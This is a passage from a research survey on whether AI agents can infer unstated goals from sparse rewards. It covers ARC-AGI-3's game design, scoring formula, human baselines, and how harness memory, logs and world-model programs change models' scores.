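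In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts using this method, compared with 49% when the researchers picked the best of its independent attempts. GPT-4.1 generated the rewards itself by rating each step of its solutions. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments in several rooms, the environment gave a reward whenever the agent completed part of a task. After enough attempts, GPT-4.1 mini scored about 20% higher with this method than with the alternatives, which included written self-criticism.

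Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt, so the models used both the scores and the longer record. But every prompt began with a description of the task, such as making 24 in the Game of 24 or doing a particular experiment in ScienceWorld. The rewards helped the models achieve a stated goal, and the results don't show whether the models could have inferred that goal from rewards alone.

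One of their experiments comes closer to a hidden target. They asked a model to write the abstracts of scientific papers that had appeared after its training ended, and scored each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while other methods soon levelled off. The model could not have remembered the real abstracts, so the scores must have guided it towards them. (A longer answer can also score higher on such a measure without being any more accurate.)

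### Successors from 2026

Few studies from 2026 test whether a model with a body can discover an unstated reward rule in a 3D or robotic setting, but several cover part of the problem. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), language models choose tests to discover hidden rules. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), they run simulated experiments to discover hidden laws of force. The models control no body in either study. The model in *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026) moves its viewpoint through 3D scenes, but it is given a question to answer.

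*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses a task similar to Feature World but much harder. The hidden rule, such as "more red pieces than blue pieces", applies to a whole scene of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. The agent starts with one scene that fits the rule and one that doesn't. It then describes a new scene, predicts whether it fits, and sees a 3D image of it with the answer. After a correct prediction, it may guess the rule. Each game allows up to 30 examples.

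When the researchers simply prompted vision-language models to play, GPT-5 mini won 36% of the 28 games and GPT-5.6 Terra won 34%. Two smaller open models won fewer than 10%. People won 73%, though they played only six of the games. GPT-5.6 Terra won 59% when it was given exact text descriptions instead of images, so much of its difficulty was with vision. Even then, it failed to find many of the rules.

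The agents also chose their tests poorly. In the text version, a random scene had an expected information gain of 0.39 bits, while scenes that GPT-5.6 Terra proposed when prompted directly averaged less than 0.2 bits. Choices were near-optimal in Feature World, where the prompt had reduced the problem to a short list of rules, but in ZendoWorld the model had to come up with the possible rules itself. The agents also proposed many scenes that repeated earlier ones.

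An agent can predict rewards well and still fail to find the target, because several wrong rules can agree with the right one on most scenes. One agent in ZendoWorld kept a set of weighted hypotheses, much as a Bayesian learner would. With the open model Qwen, it classified 81% of scenes correctly but won only 16% of the games.

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest robotic successor. An agent controls a simulated robot arm in a laboratory with 35 tasks, such as measuring the concentration of an acid or the focal length of a lens. The agent is given the goal but not the method, and the answer changes every time. It has to set up the equipment, read the instruments through cameras and decide when it has enough evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. The other four models scored 8.6% or less.

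To find out what was limiting the agents' performance, Gao and colleagues did parts of the work for them. The first four rows of the table cover the same five tasks, and the last row covers 27.

| What the agent had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Control the arm and read the instruments, with the method given | 20% | 0% | 0% |
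| Choose the method and read the instruments, while software did the handling | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Only read the instruments and work out the answer | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Only work out the answer from readings given as text | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Handling objects was the main obstacle on these tasks. The agents already knew enough physics, so giving them a written method did not help. When software did the handling, the written method lowered their scores because they followed the steps without adapting. For example, they read a pointer before it had stopped moving.

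Five of the 35 tasks asked for the best result the equipment allowed, such as the strongest bridge. These tasks most resemble searching for a hidden reward, since the agent has to try different designs and compare the results. In 80% of runs, the agents measured at most one design. Many never got a design of their own ready to measure, but some stopped by choice. Agents had more than a third of their budget left in about half of the unsuccessful runs they ended themselves.

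## Can agents work out the aim of an unfamiliar game?

By late 2026, the strongest models could work out the aim of an unfamiliar game. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without stated rules, and every leading model it tested scored below 1%. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored above 97%. How much this rise shows about models' ability to infer an unstated goal depends on how the games are designed and how ARC Prize scores them.

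### A game without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action (five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell), and many games allow only some of them. Nothing changes until the player acts. Every game has at least six levels, and the player moves to the next level by meeting the win condition. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments.

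ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes how to win three of the games. In *ls20*, the player has to move around a map, change a symbol along the way, and bring it to an object that it matches. A new player has to find out what each key does, that the symbol can change, and that it must match the object.

The official ARC-AGI-3 prompt gives a model no aim beyond winning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model receives the grid as text and the current level number after each action. A rise in the level number is therefore a sparse reward, and until the first rise, nothing confirms the model's guess about the win condition.

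The designers made the opening level a tutorial that teaches by play, and they accept that an agent may sometimes win it by luck. Random play wins the first level of the game *ls20* one time in 355. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier with new mechanics, and the designers checked that a million random steps did not complete any of them. An agent thus gets an early example of success, which it can use as evidence about the later levels.

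### Which background knowledge the games test

The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures, such as keys or flowers. They also don't use cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", or closely resemble existing video games. ARC Prize publicly identifies each game only by a four-character code, because a descriptive name might reveal the game's aim.

The designers wanted players to reason about a new situation instead of recalling a similar one. Gemini 3 Deep Think had given them reason to worry about recall. In a test on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's earlier set of puzzles with fixed examples, the model matched numbers in the puzzle to the right colour names, although the prompt didn't link the two. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

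The games still rely on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people acquire early in life. Players can expect objects to persist and collide, shapes to have symmetries and insides, things to fall or bounce, and some objects to pursue goals. An agent without these expectations would have to consider far more explanations for each change in the grid.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests little of the knowledge that helped the systems in earlier sections, such as that keys open doors or chests hold treasure. Its games are closer to the platform game in which Dubey and colleagues replaced the pictures with plain blocks. But players still bring some general knowledge of games. In all three preview games, the player must make one thing match another: a symbol in *ls20*, a pattern in *ft09* and a set of heights in *vc33*. Anyone who has done many puzzles will try matching early, and a model trained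 on descriptions of puzzles may do the same.

The agent is embodied only in a limited sense. In *ls20* it controls an object that has a position on a map, so it can reach some places and not others. In *vc33* it has no character and changes the contents of several objects by clicking. In both games, the agent's actions determine what it sees next, and inferring a target from interaction depends on this. But the agent has no limbs to control, no camera creates blind spots in its view, and it can think for as long as it likes between moves.

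### How the score works

ARC Prize counts every action that affects the game, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan, but doesn't count reasoning or other internal steps. This method draws on the EMPA study by Tsividis and colleagues. Counting actions matters because an agent can finish levels without understanding them. StochasticGoose, the agent that won a competition on the preview games, learned to predict which actions would change the image and tried those more often. It completed 18 levels but took about 256,000 actions.

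For each completed level l, the score compares the human baseline h with the agent's number of actions a:

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²).

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline gives a score of 0.25, and taking ten times as many gives 0.01. An uncompleted level scores 0. The upper limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The technical report's formula puts the limit inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its text and the current documentation from ARC Prize both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

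The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

E = min(weight of completed levels / total weight, Σ l · S_l / total weight).

The first term is an upper limit, so completing the early levels very quickly cannot make up for missing the last ones. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a small game has four levels, and an agent completes three of them.

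| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3.9 and the weights to 10, so the game score is 39%, which is below the 60% ceiling. If the agent had earned 1.15 on each of the first three levels, the average would have been 69%, and the ceiling would have reduced the game score to 60%. Completing the fourth level in 80 actions would add 10 points to the 39% score, and completing it in 40 actions would add 40 points.

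An agent can get a low score whether it finds the target on every level or only on the easiest one. In the official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. An agent that finished every level just within this limit would score 4%. One that completed only the tutorial level of a six-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/21, or 4.8%.

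### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants were asked to stop after about 20 minutes on a game. They were paid a fixed $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each person played a game only once, with the same information a model gets, and nobody mentioned ARC or AI testing to them.

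About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level is the *upper median* number of actions among the people who completed it. If four or five people did, that is the third-lowest number. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-lowest, so one lucky early choice could set a standard that careful players were unlikely to meet. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, and the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

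ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that each game was completed by some people, but a typical person scores well below 100%. The records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players completed *r11l*, but only two of fourteen completed *bp35*. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

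momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure to produce a striking result. The post estimates average human scores at 40 to 80% and objects to the noisy baseline, the squared penalty and the heavy weight on late levels. The slogan does deserve this criticism, though the formula lowers the scores of ordinary people as well as those of models. The noise is a real problem for individual games. Only two people reached the end of *sp80*, so their play alone sets the baseline for a level that provides 29% of the game's score.

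### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 private games for its competition. The next table gives scores on the semi-private games, each from a single run in which the tester supplied no web search or code tools. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between turns.

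| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Common prompt, maximum reasoning effort |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | Common prompt |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Common prompt, high reasoning effort |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard harness |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | High reasoning effort; harness not named |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort |
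| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Harness not named |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Harness not named |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Harness not named |

The dates and most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model family without naming the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% come from different harnesses, so they can't be compared directly. Under comparable conditions, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

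Progress was also uneven before that. ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached 30% in July and completed five public games that no model had finished before.

Scores on the public games are not interchangeable with these. The technical report describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the report's description, since it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

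Many cheaper and openly available models remained near the bottom. The next table also gives their scores on ARC-AGI-2, where the player sees a few examples of a transformation and applies it to a new grid.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
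| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, being able to work out a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is not enough to do well in the ARC-AGI-3 games. There, an agent has to produce its own evidence, remember it over hundreds of actions and then carry out a plan. It is unclear from the scores which of these the weaker models failed to do. Differences in harness may also explain part of the gap.

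### Separating discovery from vision and planning

To win an ARC-AGI-3 level, a model has to make sense of a grid of 4,096 cells, discover the rules and aim, and plan a route. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the discovery of rules and aim. They wrote 70 text games. Most show the current situation on a single line, and most have fewer than ten actions. The player knows there are levels to complete but has to discover the rules and what completes a level.

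Many of the games also have a *creative mode*, a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level. In one game, the player learns to build a bridge across a barrier by activating an "n". On the third level, the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. In the sandbox, the player can discover that standing on a "~" while activating the "n" makes the bridge three times as long. The player then restarts the level, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses to the goal.

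Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games when it had to discover the rules, and 69 when the prompt briefly described the rules and the win condition without giving advice on strategy. In the remaining game, it completed seven of eight levels with the description and two without it. It also almost stopped using the sandbox when it had the description. The model could therefore read the games and plan well enough to win nearly all of them, and its main difficulty was discovering the rules.

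The description supplied both the aim and the rules, so the comparison does not separate finding one from finding the other. In the bridge game, for instance, a "g" marks the goal, and the hard part is learning how to reach it. Runs that supplied only the win condition would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing the aim.

Some models discovered much more than Gemini did. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games without the rules, while the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B won one. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. These players were often puzzle enthusiasts, and some spent more than an hour on a game, so their success shows that the games can be solved, but not that most people could solve them.

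To find out how much vision contributes to the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3, researchers rewrote five of its public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. In the best runs, it averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, while the medians were 24 for the model and 23 for people. A preview version of the model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games.

This suggests that the original scores greatly understated the model's ability to discover simple rules and aims. But vision may not explain the whole difference. Some of the puzzles are spatial by nature, so turning them into text changed their logic and may have made them easier. Battleday and colleagues' harness also preserved the model's reasoning between turns.

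The technical report argues instead that difficulty reading the grids was not what held models back. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. But the harness let the model run Python code on its records, which may have helped it find things in the grids it would otherwise have missed. Either way, a score near zero in March was weak evidence that a model could not infer an unstated aim.

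### What near-perfect scores establish

The high scores are much better evidence than the low ones. An agent can approach 100% only by completing almost every level, including the last ones, which random play does not solve. To do that, it must act on the right win condition, or on one that leads to the same result, about as efficiently as the people who set the baseline. The limit of 115% allows a fast level to make up for a slow one, so a perfect score does not require beating the baseline everywhere. Even so, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

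ARC Prize says these results do not prove general intelligence, partly because the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one clear failure can rule out a hypothesis. A robot whose gripper sometimes slips cannot conclude as much from one failed attempt.

A fixed end also gives the agent information that it would lack when inferring someone's unspoken wish about a kitchen. The agent knows that the game can be won, and it can see from the level number when it has found a way to win. The designers have also made sure that people can work out the aim within a short session, starting from an easy example.

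It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still are to models. The semi-private games reach model developers' servers during testing, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak despite agreements not to keep the data. Developers could also train models on many similar games without copying the originals. Battleday and colleagues suspect that training on a wide range of games and other practice environments helps recent models with short games like these. A model trained this way would still have to find the aim of each new game, but it would start with a much better idea of what the aim might be than a person who had never seen the format.

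Success on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to harder discovery, though the evidence is a single comparison. Prime Agent, a system built around Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness. Low scores on those 20 games were expected, because Battleday and colleagues sorted the games by how poorly models did on them. Their tests ended on 11 August, before the release of GPT-6.

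## How much depends on the memory and tools around the model?

An agent with a complete list of possible targets can update its beliefs after each result and then forget the result. In an unfamiliar game, its list may be incomplete. If the agent thinks of a new explanation on level 4, it has to check that explanation against what happened on levels 1 to 3, and it can't do that from a summary that leaves out the details. In Alchemy, for example, Gemini noted that pink potions have no effect but didn't record which stone it had tried.

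A harness therefore has to preserve more than the agent's best guess. An agent that has no record of the explanations it has tested repeats its experiments. If it remembers that an explanation failed but not which observation contradicted it, it can't tell whether a revised version would fail too. If it loses what it learned on the tutorial level, it has to work out the later levels, which combine old rules with new ones, without its easiest evidence.

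*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in how much a harness saves. Saving everything makes the relevant details harder to find, but saving only a summary may discard details whose importance becomes clear much later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low on ARC-AGI-3 and blamed two features of ARC Prize's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 42 grids at most, since each has 4,096 cells, and a game can take hundreds of actions.

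OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that retained Sol's reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributed the change to Sol no longer having to work out the game afresh before each move. OpenAI also argued that the official harness had tested Sol under unusual conditions, because Sol has these features in training and in OpenAI's products.

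ARC Prize had chosen a generic harness on purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps the comparison between models fair. It also wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who build software for a particular task. The Decoder had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a familiar game with the Duke University harness, but scored 0% on an unfamiliar one with the same harness.

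ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet then accepted part of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

The headline comparison was misleading, though, because it set Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. Using ARC Prize's results for each game, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *VISTA* that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that the official harness had lowered Sol's score, but not that Sol plays better than Opus 5.

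### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results for both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter compacts long conversations and preserves the model's reasoning in a form ARC Prize cannot read. In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

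| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
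| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores with the Standard harness (62.7%) and the Provider Adapter (99.9%) come from different effort settings. Preserving the reasoning added 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. It also made the effort setting matter little. Astra scored above 96% even with no extra reasoning, while its scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The small differences between the Provider Adapter scores mean little because each score comes from a single run.

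Preserving the reasoning also saved money at every setting. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Even so, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. (All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy.)

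With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games the AI solved.

ARC Prize also examined the notes that Astra chose to keep, which used a shorthand Astra had invented. In the game *s5i5*, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for three changes to two mechanisms, whose colours are 8 and 10. Another note gave the coordinates of the button for each operation. In *wa30*, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

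The published examples cover the current situation, the controls and the next steps, but none lists an explanation that Astra had ruled out. Such omissions could explain some of the gap between the harnesses. However, ARC Prize cannot identify what the notes lacked because it cannot read the preserved reasoning.

### A complete log

Fox and colleagues tested a human-readable log. They gave it to ordinary coding agents, which can read and write files and run programs. After every action, the harness records the level, the attempt, the score, a summary of the agent's plan, the action and the resulting grid. The agent searches the log by text or with Python, for example to find every action that changed the score.

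The comparison agents had the same tools and could write their own notes, but had no log. With a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 scored 94.6%, or 97.4% counting the better of two attempts.

The agents also needed tools to analyse the log. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1% with the log, about the same as the 24.0% it scored with every tool and no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and letting the agent write and edit files raised it to 41.2%.

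The agent's own notes hardly mattered when it had the log. When Fox and colleagues wiped the agent's working files after every call to the model, the score fell from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log and from 24.0% to 19.9% without it.

The log helped most in games where the current screen leaves out something important. In *m0r0*, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In *sb26* and *cd82*, the screen shows most of what the player needs, and both agents did well.

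### Searching without inferring an aim

An agent can also keep a thorough record without inferring anything about its goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, December 2025) describes an explorer that uses no language model and never guesses how to win.

The explorer divides each image into patches of a single colour and hides what looks like a status bar. It stores each distinct image as a state in a graph, with a link for every action that leads from one state to another. In games played by clicking, it sorts the patches into five priority groups by size, shape and colour, so that likely buttons come first. If the current state has an untested action in the groups in use, the explorer picks one at random. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. When no such state is left, it adds the next group. The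 only sign it gets of having won is a change of level.

The six games in the ARC-AGI-3 preview had 52 levels. In eight-hour runs, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, the explorer completed a median of 30 levels. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19, and random play completed nine. On the three private games, under the same limit, the explorer completed ten levels, random play completed six, and an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write code completed five. The explorer came third in the official competition, despite a bug that sometimes made it reset the game repeatedly.

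These results show that an agent can complete many early levels without inferring the aim, provided it can take many actions. The method failed in later levels of *ft09* and *ls20*, which have too many states to search. Suppose a puzzle has 20 cells, and each click changes a cell to the next of three colours. There are about 3.5 billion possible patterns, but a player who knows which pattern to make needs at most 40 clicks.

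### Three ways to store and test a world model

Three harnesses from 2026 help a model keep and correct a world model. In these games, the world model has to include what ends the level.

In *Schema*, the model writes its world model as a program that predicts the result of any action, including whether it completes the level. The harness replays the whole history through the program and reports every wrong prediction, and the model revises the program. The model then chooses a goal, which can be winning the level or setting up a test of an uncertain rule, and uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches it. The harness carries out these actions one at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a result differs from the prediction. In *ls20*, for example, an incomplete program may predict that the player's symbol will stay orange. If the symbol turns blue, the harness cancels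 the remaining actions and the model revises the program to account for the change.

Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with *Schema*, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 62.3% to 96.7% at max effort, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. The researchers then tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human solutions, changing one part at a time.

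| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No tools for checking the program against the history | 62.3% |
| No tools for searching inside the program | 59.2% |
| Written description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking of predictions during a plan | 52.4% |

Two cases show why the checks matter. In *ar25*, without the history check, the model made a change that improved its predictions on the current level but reduced the program's agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. In *ls20*, the model treated refuelling stations as reusable, although they work only once. Without checks during the plan, it carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

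*OPINE-World* also tests a program by replay. The program has a part T that predicts the next state and a part R that predicts the reward, and for every recorded step i it must satisfy

T(sᵢ, aᵢ) = sᵢ₊₁ and R(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) = rᵢ.

The second condition tests the agent's hypothesis about its goal. In *ft09*, R might predict a reward when every cell matches the colour shown by its neighbouring clue. But before the first win, every recorded reward is the same, so any win condition the agent has not yet met will pass the test. The agent therefore plans a route to a state where R predicts a reward. If no reward comes, it has a counterexample and must revise its hypothesis.

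OPINE-World stores two other kinds of information with the program. One is a count of the results the agent has seen for each combination of action, object type, and context. The games are deterministic, so if the same combination has produced two different results, the agent has overlooked something. The other is a set of written notes containing candidate goals, open questions, and old explanations with the observations behind them. In a test on five games, the agent needed more actions, program revisions, and tokens per level without these notes.

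With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3%. Without the counts, Opus 4.8 scored 58.2% and completed 12 games instead of 20. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one observed 449. Both correctly modelled more than 96% of the effects they saw, so the reduced system fell short in collecting evidence rather than in explaining it.

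VISTA, a harness by Han and colleagues, shows the model the game as images and saves every frame, including the animation between moves. The model can call up any earlier frame, enlarge part of it or read the exact colour of a pixel. It keeps one file for what it has learned about the game and another for the current situation. VISTA does not ask the model to write a program. Instead, the model predicts the result of each action in ordinary language before acting, and afterwards it can check an idea against the original frames. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 completed all 25 public games and scored 100%, using 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline.

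Han and colleagues built up the harness in stages with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.3% |
| Images instead of text | 47.3% |
| More actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files of notes | 70.1% |
| All past frames, with tools to inspect them | 94.1% |
| Exact pixel colours | 99.0% |

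Access to past frames added 24 points even though the model already had its notes and a continuous conversation. The benefit of images over text seems to depend on the rest of the harness. With the full harness, text grids did about as well as images but used more than twice as many tokens per game. The model also scored 84.1% on 3D versions of the games, although it took 20,640 actions, more than the human total for the original games.

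### Harnesses that models build for themselves

People designed all of these harnesses, but in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked models to write their own. Each model started from a minimal set of files, wrote a complete harness and used it to play five public games. It then received the scores, costs and records of play, and could revise the harness twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other public games. They ran this process 27 times, three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

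The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games that supplied feedback, but by 2.8 points on the 20 new games (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), where 15 harnesses improved and 12 got worse.

Changes to memory raised or lowered scores substantially. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness handled memory, observations and the limit on actions, and its score on the new games rose from 29.2% to 53.6% at about the same cost. In another, Sol replaced a linked series of requests with separate ones and a limited memory, which cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game but lowered the score from 44.0% to 22.0%.

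The models could have kept an earlier version but never did. If the researchers had always chosen the version that scored best on the first five games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.5 points, and only five harnesses would have got worse. But they devised this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

The final harnesses that Claude Opus 5 wrote at extra-high effort averaged 40.0% on the new games. At the same effort, Opus 5 scored 100% with *Tycho* (2026), a human-designed harness in which the model decides whether to build a program. Lehmann and Vahdati point out that Tycho keeps the complete history available, while Opus 5's own harnesses relied mainly on prewritten code and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

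### What comes from the model and what from the record

To separate the effects of the model and the harness, researchers have to vary both. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a program simulating each game, simplified it and checked it against past observations. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), added these requirements one at a time to a simpler version that only had to keep a written description of the game. Each combination played the 25 public games once.

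| Model and effort | Written description | Program | Program with simplification | Program with simplification and replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

A better model and more effort raised the simplest version's score by 38 points, while the versions never differed by more than 15 points within a row. Replay checks helped in every row, but simply requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four. With GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, the agent needed only a written description to complete every public level, and it used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

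All four versions in Rodionov's study could run Python and kept their files and saved observations throughout a game. The study therefore shows that strong models don't need a prescribed form of world model, but not that they can do without those saved files and observations. The results from PRO-LONG and VISTA are consistent with this, since both harnesses did much better with access to the original observations and neither required a program.

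The model itself infers the task, because these harnesses contain no rules or aims for particular games. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so that gain came from the newer model. Preserving Astra's reasoning and compacting its conversations then raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6% at max effort. The same changes would not necessarily help other models as much, because a model has to be able to use what the harness preserves. When Lehmann and Vahdati gave harnesses written by Sol to two weaker models, Terra and Luna, the two models' scores did not improve. Sol scored close to zero with harnesses written by Claude Sonnet.

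## Why do agents settle on the wrong target?

An agent settles on a target when it stops considering alternatives and acts on one explanation of how to win. It can settle on a wrong explanation even after seeing the evidence against it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, May 2026) examines how this happened in 160 replays of the two models.

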